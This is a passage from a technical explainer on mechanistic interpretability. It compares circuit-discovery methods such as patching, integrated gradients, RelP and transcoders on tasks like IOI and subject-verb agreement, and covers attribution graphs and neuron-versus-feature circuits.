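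Part of the reason may be that exact patching's averages are noisier, because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. The more basic problem is that exact patching measures each edge's effect with all the others intact, whereas a circuit test removes thousands of edges at once.

In such cases, integrated gradients can estimate the joint effect better than the exact single-unit effects it approximates. In the earlier example of m = min(a + b, 1), with both units at 1 in the base run and 0 in the counterfactual run, exact patching gives each unit a score of 0. If both units move along the path together, their sum falls below 1 after the halfway point, and from there the gradient for each is 1. Each unit gets a score of size 0.5, and these add up to the true joint effect of size 1.

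The IOI circuit contains an example of this. With ordinary patching, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, although the name movers are mainly responsible for the behaviour in an undisturbed run. They then averaged over experiments that held some later heads at their base values, so those heads couldn't compensate. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, while the backups' was 0.60. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, the effect patching measures for one component includes its interactions with others, so the component can look irrelevant or more important than it is, depending on the state of the others.

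Interactions between units are only part of the explanation. A method in the benchmark that learns which edges to keep by removing many at once wasn't the best either. Exact patching can still beat the approximations when there are few units. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ranked attention heads with each method and scored the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, giving small circuits more weight. Exact patching averaged 0.59, EAP 0.53 and EAP-IG 0.48.

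Their own method, JuntaLearner, patches random sets of heads and learns which sets have the largest joint effect, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. With one fixed configuration per model, it matched exact patching at 0.59. On the slowest Llama task it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching, because its running time doesn't depend on the number of units. On the smaller models it was slower than exact patching. Holding later heads at their base values had corrected the ranking of the name movers, but doing this for every eligible head lowered all of JuntaLearner's scores on GPT-2 and Llama. Most of the benefit came from patching heads in sets.

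### Later results on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B. Its IOI distance was 0.01, the same as for EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Averaged over five tasks, RelP scored 0.08, the same as EAP and slightly better than EAP-IG over inputs, which scored 0.10. They reported only the best-performing variant of RelP, so its lead over EAP-IG is uncertain. RelP's large advantage in correlation with real patching didn't appear on this benchmark, perhaps because simpler methods already rank large components well enough in this model.

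*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One team discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign across samples, which gave IOI distances of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen. Another averaged the scores of several methods, which raised the CPR for GPT-2 from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43 but left the distance at 0.03. The third scored whole paths from input to output. Like exact edge patching, this did very well on GPT-2 (a distance of 0.02) and badly on Qwen (0.57). *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports IOI distances comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG, so there is little room left for improvement on this task by this measure.

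CPR has no upper limit, and reported values have risen sharply. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks first on the public leaderboard with an average of 5.6, while the runner-up averages 1.95. Its method learns the units' scores by gradient descent. Each step picks a random circuit size, mixes counterfactual values into the units that currently score too low to be in the circuit, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. A single ranking therefore has to work at every size. After one step of the simplest kind of training, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients, and further training improves the scores.

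A CPR of 5.6 means an average faithfulness of 5.6, where 1 would match the full model. These circuits are very good at producing the right answer, partly because they leave out components that work against it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues checked the released circuits of heads and MLPs on all twelve combinations of model and task in the benchmark. Their totals imply an average distance of about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random scores averaged about 0.72 in the original benchmark, but the comparison is rough because those scores were for edges rather than components. Still, a circuit that overshoots this far is a poor description of how the model itself arrives at "Mary". It overshoots because Matryoshka attribution maximised the logit difference rather than matching it to the full model's.

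The benchmark ranks heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, so it gives only indirect evidence about scoring SAE features. Direct evidence comes from experiments on subject-verb agreement and arithmetic. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored SAE features in Pythia-70M and found that RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. Arora, Acharya and colleagues scored features of Llama's MLP outputs at each token and scored the reconstruction error separately. Their method again had the highest CPR. On a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts only whether the right answer still scores highest, it did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others.

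## Joining features into a circuit

A ranked list of features shows which ones matter for an answer, but it doesn't show how they influence one another. To explain a behaviour step by step, researchers also need scores for the connections between features. Marks and colleagues developed a way to get both kinds of score, and tested it on subject-verb agreement. Its prompts form counterfactual pairs, as IOI sentences do:

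- Base: "The girls that the teacher sees" (next word: "have")
- Counterfactual: "The girl that the teacher sees" (next word: "has")

The nearest noun, "teacher", is singular in both prompts, so the model needs information from the start of the sentence to choose the verb.

### Building a sparse feature circuit

The method needs an SAE at every site where the circuit may contain features. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for the token embeddings and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input vector has dimensions. For the larger Gemma 2 2B, they used public SAEs with 16,384 features each.

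At each site they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Every feature at every token becomes a node in a graph, and so does every error. They then take four steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the features' strengths and the errors.
2. Score each node, using integrated gradients because plain gradients underestimated effects in the earliest layers.
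3. Average the scores over many pairs with the same sentence structure, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute size.
4. Score the connections between the remaining nodes, and keep those above a second threshold.

The score of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node v is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (∂v/∂u) · (∂m/∂v)

where u′ is the counterfactual value of u and m is the logit difference. The middle factor is the gradient with all nodes between u and v held constant, so the edge includes only the direct influence of u on v. Suppose a "plural noun" feature at "girls" falls from 4 to 0 in the counterfactual run. If a later "plural verb next" feature has a slope of 0.5 with respect to it, and the logit difference has a slope of 0.3 with respect to that later feature, the edge scores −4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.6.

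### The circuit for agreement

To get circuits small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B. Both circuits contain two routes. In one, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural feed features that promote matching verbs. In the other, features that mark the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of that clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural.

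The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars have", shares more than 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses. Both models therefore seem to handle the two structures in much the same way.

These descriptions cover only part of the behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the circuits the researchers interpreted have a faithfulness of just 0.21. Larger circuits account for most of the performance, with about 100 nodes in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma. However, the test left out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. It therefore gives no evidence about how the models first detect the subject's number.

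### How much depends on the error nodes

The figures of 100 and 500 nodes include error nodes, which makes the circuits look simpler than they are. A feature node holds one number, while an error node holds a vector, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70M. An error node also has no label, so a route through it is only partly explained.

Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but also removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written, so information deleted there has few other ways to reach the output.

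The features did better on the completeness test, where ablating only a few feature nodes destroyed performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. So the model can't choose the verb from the reconstruction errors alone, but the features don't reproduce its full performance without those errors.

### Removing features from a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people can use a circuit's features to change a model's behaviour as intended. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced set, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

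They then computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, using zero as the replacement value because there were no counterfactual pairs. They examined each feature, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Many of the 55 responded to gendered pronouns or names. Finally, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data, with the 55 features still at zero.

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
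|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features set to zero | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Irrelevant features set to zero, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The retrained classifier came close to this rate and did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no balanced data to correct it.

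In Gemma, removing 43 of 46 features lowered the gender figure to 51.5%, but profession accuracy reached only 76.0%. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0%. Only after retraining did removing features beat a competing method on Gemma. That method, which classifies texts by their similarity to a chosen list of concepts, reached 90.2% on Gemma and 83.3% on Pythia.

This is good evidence that the node scores find features with real effects, and that people can label those features well enough to choose between them. It doesn't test the edges, because the researchers used the circuit only as a list of features to inspect.

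### The obstacle in MLP layers

An edge score based on a gradient applies only to the prompts on which someone computed it. MLP layers make this a serious limitation. Consider a feature with direction f before an MLP and a feature with direction g after it. The part of the MLP's output that lies along g is, apart from a constant,

Σₖ (g · w_out,k) φ(w_in,k · x + bₖ)

where k runs over the MLP neurons, w_in,k is the direction that neuron k reads and w_out,k the direction it writes. If the strength of the first feature rises slightly, this changes at the rate

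Σₖ (g · w_out,k) φ′(w_in,k · x + bₖ) (w_in,k · f)

The slope φ′ depends on the whole activation x, so the connection between the two features changes with everything else in the token's vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that SAE features are usually mixtures of a very large number of neurons. The sum therefore has too many terms to follow one by one.

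For example, a feature for Polish surnames might activate a later feature on one prompt. Patching on that prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether a Polish surname would fail to activate it in another sentence.

### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by approximating the whole MLP instead of reconstructing a single activation. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

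z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared error of this prediction plus the same L1 penalty as in an SAE. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector fᵢ, which the feature writes to the residual stream.

Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons, the direct connection between features in different layers no longer passes through their nonlinearities. At a single token, the contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j is

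zᵢ · (fᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor, feature i's strength, depends on the prompt, but the second, fᵢ · eⱼ, depends only on the trained weights, so researchers can look up which features could activate feature j before running any text through the model. If fᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 when its strength is 3 and nothing when it is inactive.

Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same idea to the vocabulary by multiplying a feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames.

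The researchers also compared transcoders with SAEs. Without knowing which method a feature came from, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features in Pythia-410M to be interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. In three models, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with a similar number of active features. The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because they tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for SAEs.

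However, the readable weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the model only to the extent that the transcoder responds to inputs like the MLP it imitates.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Models often repeat or strengthen the same information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from one transcoder per layer contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten such paths with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

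a⁽ⁱ⁾ = JumpReLU(W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ x⁽ⁱ⁾)

ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Σₖ W_dec⁽ᵏ→ⁱ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over layers k ≤ i

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream at layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the predicted MLP output. In the Copenhagen example, the chain collapses into features in layer 1.

The shorter path is easier to read, but it may not match the steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. The cross-layer transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties favoured this solution.

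Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their best one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original had predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers carry over into later ones, which makes it harder to match the original.

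To explain a particular prompt, they use a more accurate version, the local replacement model. It differs in two ways:

- It adds the transcoder's error at each token and layer back in, as a constant.
- It fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run, as RelP does in its backward pass.

The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match isn't evidence that the features are correct. Fixing the attention weights makes all direct connections between features linear, including those that pass from one token to another. The head still copies information in this version, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, but the graph no longer includes the computation that determines where the head attends.

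An attribution graph displays the local replacement model as a network. Its nodes are active features, token embeddings, error terms and output logits. The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's strength times its linear connection to the later one. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinearity, apart from any constant offset. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past one.

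Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that an attribution graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B typically contains between 600 and 5,000 features, and that an experienced researcher may need about two hours to read one. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles.

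An attribution graph explains one prompt, whereas the circuits of Marks and colleagues explain the difference between two. The graph normally shows only active features, so it can miss a feature whose absence matters. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, where features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To find it, they compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in either. Explaining a counterfactual pair requires the same kind of comparison.

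### Checking a graph by intervention

The local replacement model can match the original model's output without using the same mechanism, so researchers test its edges by changing features in the original model. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball", one path starts at the word "sport" and another at Jordan's name. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the group of features on either path, the score of "basketball" fell sharply, but the other group changed much less. This supports the claim that the two paths run in parallel.

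They also tested the graphs in bulk. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

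The individual case studies are weaker tests than they may appear, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed during these interventions, as in the graph.

Birardi and Paulo let the attention weights change. On prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed features for one state, amplified features for another, and checked whether Gemma 2 2B named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. They tried several combinations of features and strengths for each pair and counted the best, so 72.8% is not the success rate of a single fixed intervention. They did the same with the random features, so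 the search alone doesn't explain the gap.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two common scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The best value for both is one. The completeness of a circuit under ablation is a different measure, and its best value is zero.

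Suppose an output logit gets 90% of its input from a single feature and 10% from an error node. The feature gets 80% of its own input from the tokens and 20% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The logit has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, so the completeness score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85

The replacement score falls with every extra step in a path, which is one reason cross-layer transcoders do well on it. If each step loses a fifth of the influence to errors, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%.

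Several groups have reproduced the method with open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama transcoder has about a million features and took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs. The table compares these results with graphs from Ameisen and colleagues for a single prompt, and with two selections of features from the graph for the Dallas prompt.

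| Features in the graph | Model | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 18-layer research model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer, 10 million features in total | 18-layer research model | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Open cross-layer transcoders | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| 458 features, grouped automatically | Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.53 |
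| 21 features, grouped by hand | Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The open transcoders have the highest scores, but this doesn't show they are better than Anthropic's, since the models and prompts differ. The scores in the last two rows are lower partly because they count every feature outside the selection as an error.

A high replacement score also doesn't mean that a graph is easy to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a score of 1.0. Such a graph has no reconstruction error, but it may contain too many active neurons to read.

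### What frozen attention leaves out of IOI

Neither score penalizes a graph for leaving the frozen attention weights unexplained, so a graph could score 1.0 on both without showing why any head attends where it does. Determining where heads attend is the central step in the IOI task.

According to Wang and colleagues, name movers attend to "Mary" because S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. An attribution graph treats the resulting attention weight as fixed. It would contain an edge from features at the word "Mary" to the output "Mary", but no edge for the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' attention. The second "John" would appear only through information that heads copy from it, not through its effect on where they attend.

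A graph like this attributes the answer "Mary" to the earlier word "Mary". But the counterfactual sentence also contains that word, and its answer is "John". Comparing the graphs for the two sentences would show that the name movers' attention had shifted from one name to the other, but not what caused the shift.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the same failure on a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt". Their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the first "Sally" directly to the predicted "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". They say that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

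Interventions that hold attention weights fixed wouldn't reveal the problem. In such a test, suppressing a "John is repeated" feature might barely change the answer, even if it would change where the name movers attend in a normal run.

The circuits of Marks and colleagues don't have this gap, because their gradients pass through the attention weights. A feature that changes where a head attends can therefore get a high score. But the edge combines that effect with the feature's effect on what the head copies, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered.

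### Adding attention scores to the graph

The missing step has a convenient mathematical form. A head's query and key both come from the residual stream. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(t) aⱼ(s) (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where aᵢ(t) is the strength of feature i at position t, vᵢ is its direction, and the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights.

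Suppose that at the final "to", a "name comes next" feature has strength 2 and a "John is repeated" feature has strength 3. A general "name" feature is active with strength 1 at both "Mary" and the first "John", and a "John" feature is active with strength 1 at the latter. Let the pair "name comes next" and "name" have a weight of 1, and the pair "John is repeated" and "John" a weight of −1. Then

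score for "Mary" = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

score for "John" = 2 × 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 × (−1) = −1

If we ignore all other tokens, the softmax gives "Mary" 95% of the attention. In the counterfactual sentence, "Mary is repeated" would replace "John is repeated", and the head would attend more to "John". A real name mover might instead combine a feature for "the second name is repeated" with one for "second name", which would produce the same attention weights. Listing the feature pairs would show whether the head relies on the name or on its position, but patching the whole head can't show this.

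*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) applied this idea to IOI in GPT-2 small. It traced the answer through SAE features, identified the important attention heads, and attributed their attention scores to earlier features. The result largely agreed with the head-level account, with features that correspond to name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads. Seven of the ten heads the paper lists have the same role in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

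In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this kind of breakdown to attribution graphs and calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. Head contributions are difficult to calculate with transcoders because information can pass through a different head in every layer. With twelve heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes across five layers. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer, but this lost the linear connections through MLPs that transcoders provide.

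On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that copy "Sally" respond partly to a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at that word. When they removed this feature only from the computation of those heads' attention scores, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that other heads compensate when only a few are changed, much like the backup heads in IOI.

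Their method explains a head's score for one position at a time, but the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores for all the others. To explain why a name mover attends to "Mary", researchers also need to know why its score for "John" is lower. They still have to look for such comparisons by hand. In models that use rotary position embeddings, the scores also depend on positional information that isn't in the residual stream.

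Another approach is to replace attention layers with sparse, interpretable units, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this for a two-layer model and recovered its induction circuit, but the model was too simple to show much else. Since then, a team at Fudan University has combined these attention units with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba.

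*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying the components that cause a head to attend to a particular token, along with the low-dimensional signals those components use. The method needs only a single run and no replacement model.

Retraining can also make the attention itself simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained GPT-2 to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping its prediction loss almost the same (about 3.50, up from 3.48). Only 0.22% of the possible connections remained active. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and retrained models and compared ten attribution graphs, including some for IOI. To account for 90% of the influence along an average edge, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer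 heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended positions. Attributing a graph's edges to attention took several minutes instead of several hours. However, these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may select "Mary" differently.

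## Whether features give smaller circuits than neurons

A feature circuit requires a trained dictionary at every site it covers, while a neuron circuit requires none. The usual argument for this extra work is that features give much smaller circuits. Two early comparisons seemed to support this, but one compared features with hidden dimensions and the other used a crude method to choose its neurons. In later experiments with MLP neurons, most of the difference in size disappeared, at least on subject-verb agreement.

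### The early evidence for features

When Marks and colleagues built their circuits for subject-verb agreement, they ran the same procedure again with what they called neurons in place of SAE features. They then plotted faithfulness against the number of nodes:

| Model | Feature nodes needed for most of the performance | "Neurons" needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
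| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The completeness test gave a similar result. Ablating a few features was enough to destroy performance, but doing the same with neurons meant ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The feature counts include error nodes, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge can't be compared fairly with neurons. Each error node is a whole vector, so three of them in Pythia-70M hold about as many numbers as the 1,500-neuron circuit. The larger problem is that the experiment used hidden dimensions as its neurons. It is good evidence that features beat hidden dimensions, but it didn't test MLP neurons.

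Ameisen and colleagues used MLP neurons as a baseline for their transcoders. They set every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold to zero, varied the threshold, and measured reconstruction error, the number of active units and interpretability. Transcoders did substantially better on all three.

However, choosing neurons by activation can keep ones that have little influence on the answer. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 contributes about 0.3 if the output's slope with respect to it is 0.1, while a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 4 contributes about 2. An activation threshold of 1 would keep the first and discard the second. Arora and colleagues point out that the more natural control is missing, which would be to trace a circuit through all the neurons and keep those with the highest attribution scores. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves expected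 graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

### Why the MLP's inner vector is a better basis

In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons, which are the entries of its inner vector h. Its output, m = W_out h + b_out, has 4,096 entries. The nonlinearity gives h a privileged basis, but m has none because the model only adds it to the residual stream.

This has a direct effect on circuit size. If neuron k changes by an amount Δ, the output changes by Δ times the neuron's output direction, which usually has non-zero entries in nearly all 4,096 coordinates. Suppose each of those entries is 1/64 or −1/64, so that the direction has length 1, and suppose a later layer reads along exactly this direction. The effect on that layer is then

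Δ × (1/4,096 + 1/4,096 + …) = Δ

with one term per coordinate. A circuit made of neurons captures all of it with one node, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs 3,277 nodes to capture 80%. Real output directions are less even, and several neurons can share a coordinate, so the actual ratio should be smaller.

Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the privileged basis explains their results, and the distribution of their attribution scores fits this hypothesis. MLP neurons had more spread-out scores than the other coordinates, with more extreme values, so a few high-scoring neurons accounted for more of the total. The important neurons were also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

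### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of sentence:

| Structure | Base prompt and next word | Counterfactual prompt and next word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" (are) | "The parent" (is) |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" (like) | "The athlete that the manager" (likes) |
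| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" (does) | "The athletes that the managers like" (do) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" (have) | "The secretary near the cars" (has) |

For each structure, they scored units on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, set the rest to their means, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They tested MLP neurons, coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and SAE features at those same three sites. The SAEs were public and had eight times as many features as input dimensions, and their error terms could be included in the circuit.

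Each circuit contained only one kind of unit. When the researchers tested MLP neurons, they ablated the other MLP neurons but let the attention heads run as usual, so the score measures how much of the MLPs' contribution the circuit recovers, not how much of the whole model it explains. The comparison between the three MLP options is fair in this respect because all three start from the same fully ablated model. W_out is linear, so setting all the neurons to their means produces the same output as setting all the output coordinates, or all the SAE features and errors, to theirs.

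When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients as the scoring method, MLP neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP output coordinates, but SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons. That advantage disappeared when they switched to RelP, which freezes the nonlinearities and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token, achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the circuits of MLP-output SAE features only slightly and didn't help the residual-stream SAEs.

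MLP neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives when the researchers scored units without counterfactual prompts, using only the original sentences and zero as the comparison value. This matters for behaviours where nobody can write matched pairs.

The results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar but a little weaker. MLP neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, and they came close to SAE features but did not clearly match them. Widening the 2B model's SAEs from about 16,000 features to 65,000 made little difference. Marks and colleagues had needed 50,000 hidden dimensions in the same 2B model, which suggests that their result depended more on the choice of "neuron" than on any general advantage of features.

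However, a circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. To study the edges between neurons, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges per sentence. RelP did better than the alternatives when it counted only direct effects, but it still needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to exceed 80% faithfulness. They didn't run the same test on edges between SAE features, so it isn't clear whether features would need fewer.

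Nor does agreement stand for every task. Circuits of MLP neurons have done poorly on IOI, where attention heads do most of the work.

### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement experiment provides little evidence about whether people can understand the neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had earlier studied with a cross-layer transcoder. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and attributed the sum of its five highest logits to individual neurons. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum.

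From these they picked 23 neurons whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same groups had appeared in the transcoder study, which used a different model.

The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. They also tested one "say a capital" neuron alone on all 50 questions in their set. Scaling it by a factor between 0 and 2 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

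This is good evidence that single neurons can have clear and sizeable effects, but weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the reasoning steps from the neurons alone. The researchers knew which categories to look for, set aside 234 of the 257 neurons, excluded another 12 by hand, and chose the scaling factor for each group. Ameisen and colleagues also grouped features by hand, so transcoders don't avoid this problem. Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as their first limitation.

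### Transcoder features that resemble single neurons

If neurons and features give circuits of similar size, they might represent the same things. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They found that many transcoder features are each close to a copy of a single neuron, unlike SAE features, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had described as mixtures of very many neurons.

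Their test has to account for the gated MLPs in current models, where each neuron's activation is a product:

a = σ(g) · u

Here g and u are the dot products of the input with two learned vectors, and σ is a smooth function that is close to g when g is large and positive. For a strongly active neuron, then,

a ≈ g · u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of its two vectors and strongly negative when it lies along their difference, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

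They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder vector is similar to one of these two input directions and its decoder vector to the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Chance doesn't explain such matches. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions and 20,480 signed neurons per layer, and a random direction's best match among that many other random directions would have a similarity of about 0.08.

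The researchers examined 13 public transcoders. These are some of the results two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
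| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as other features. They make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of an attribution graph for every transcoder but one. They are much rarer in early layers, and almost absent from the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

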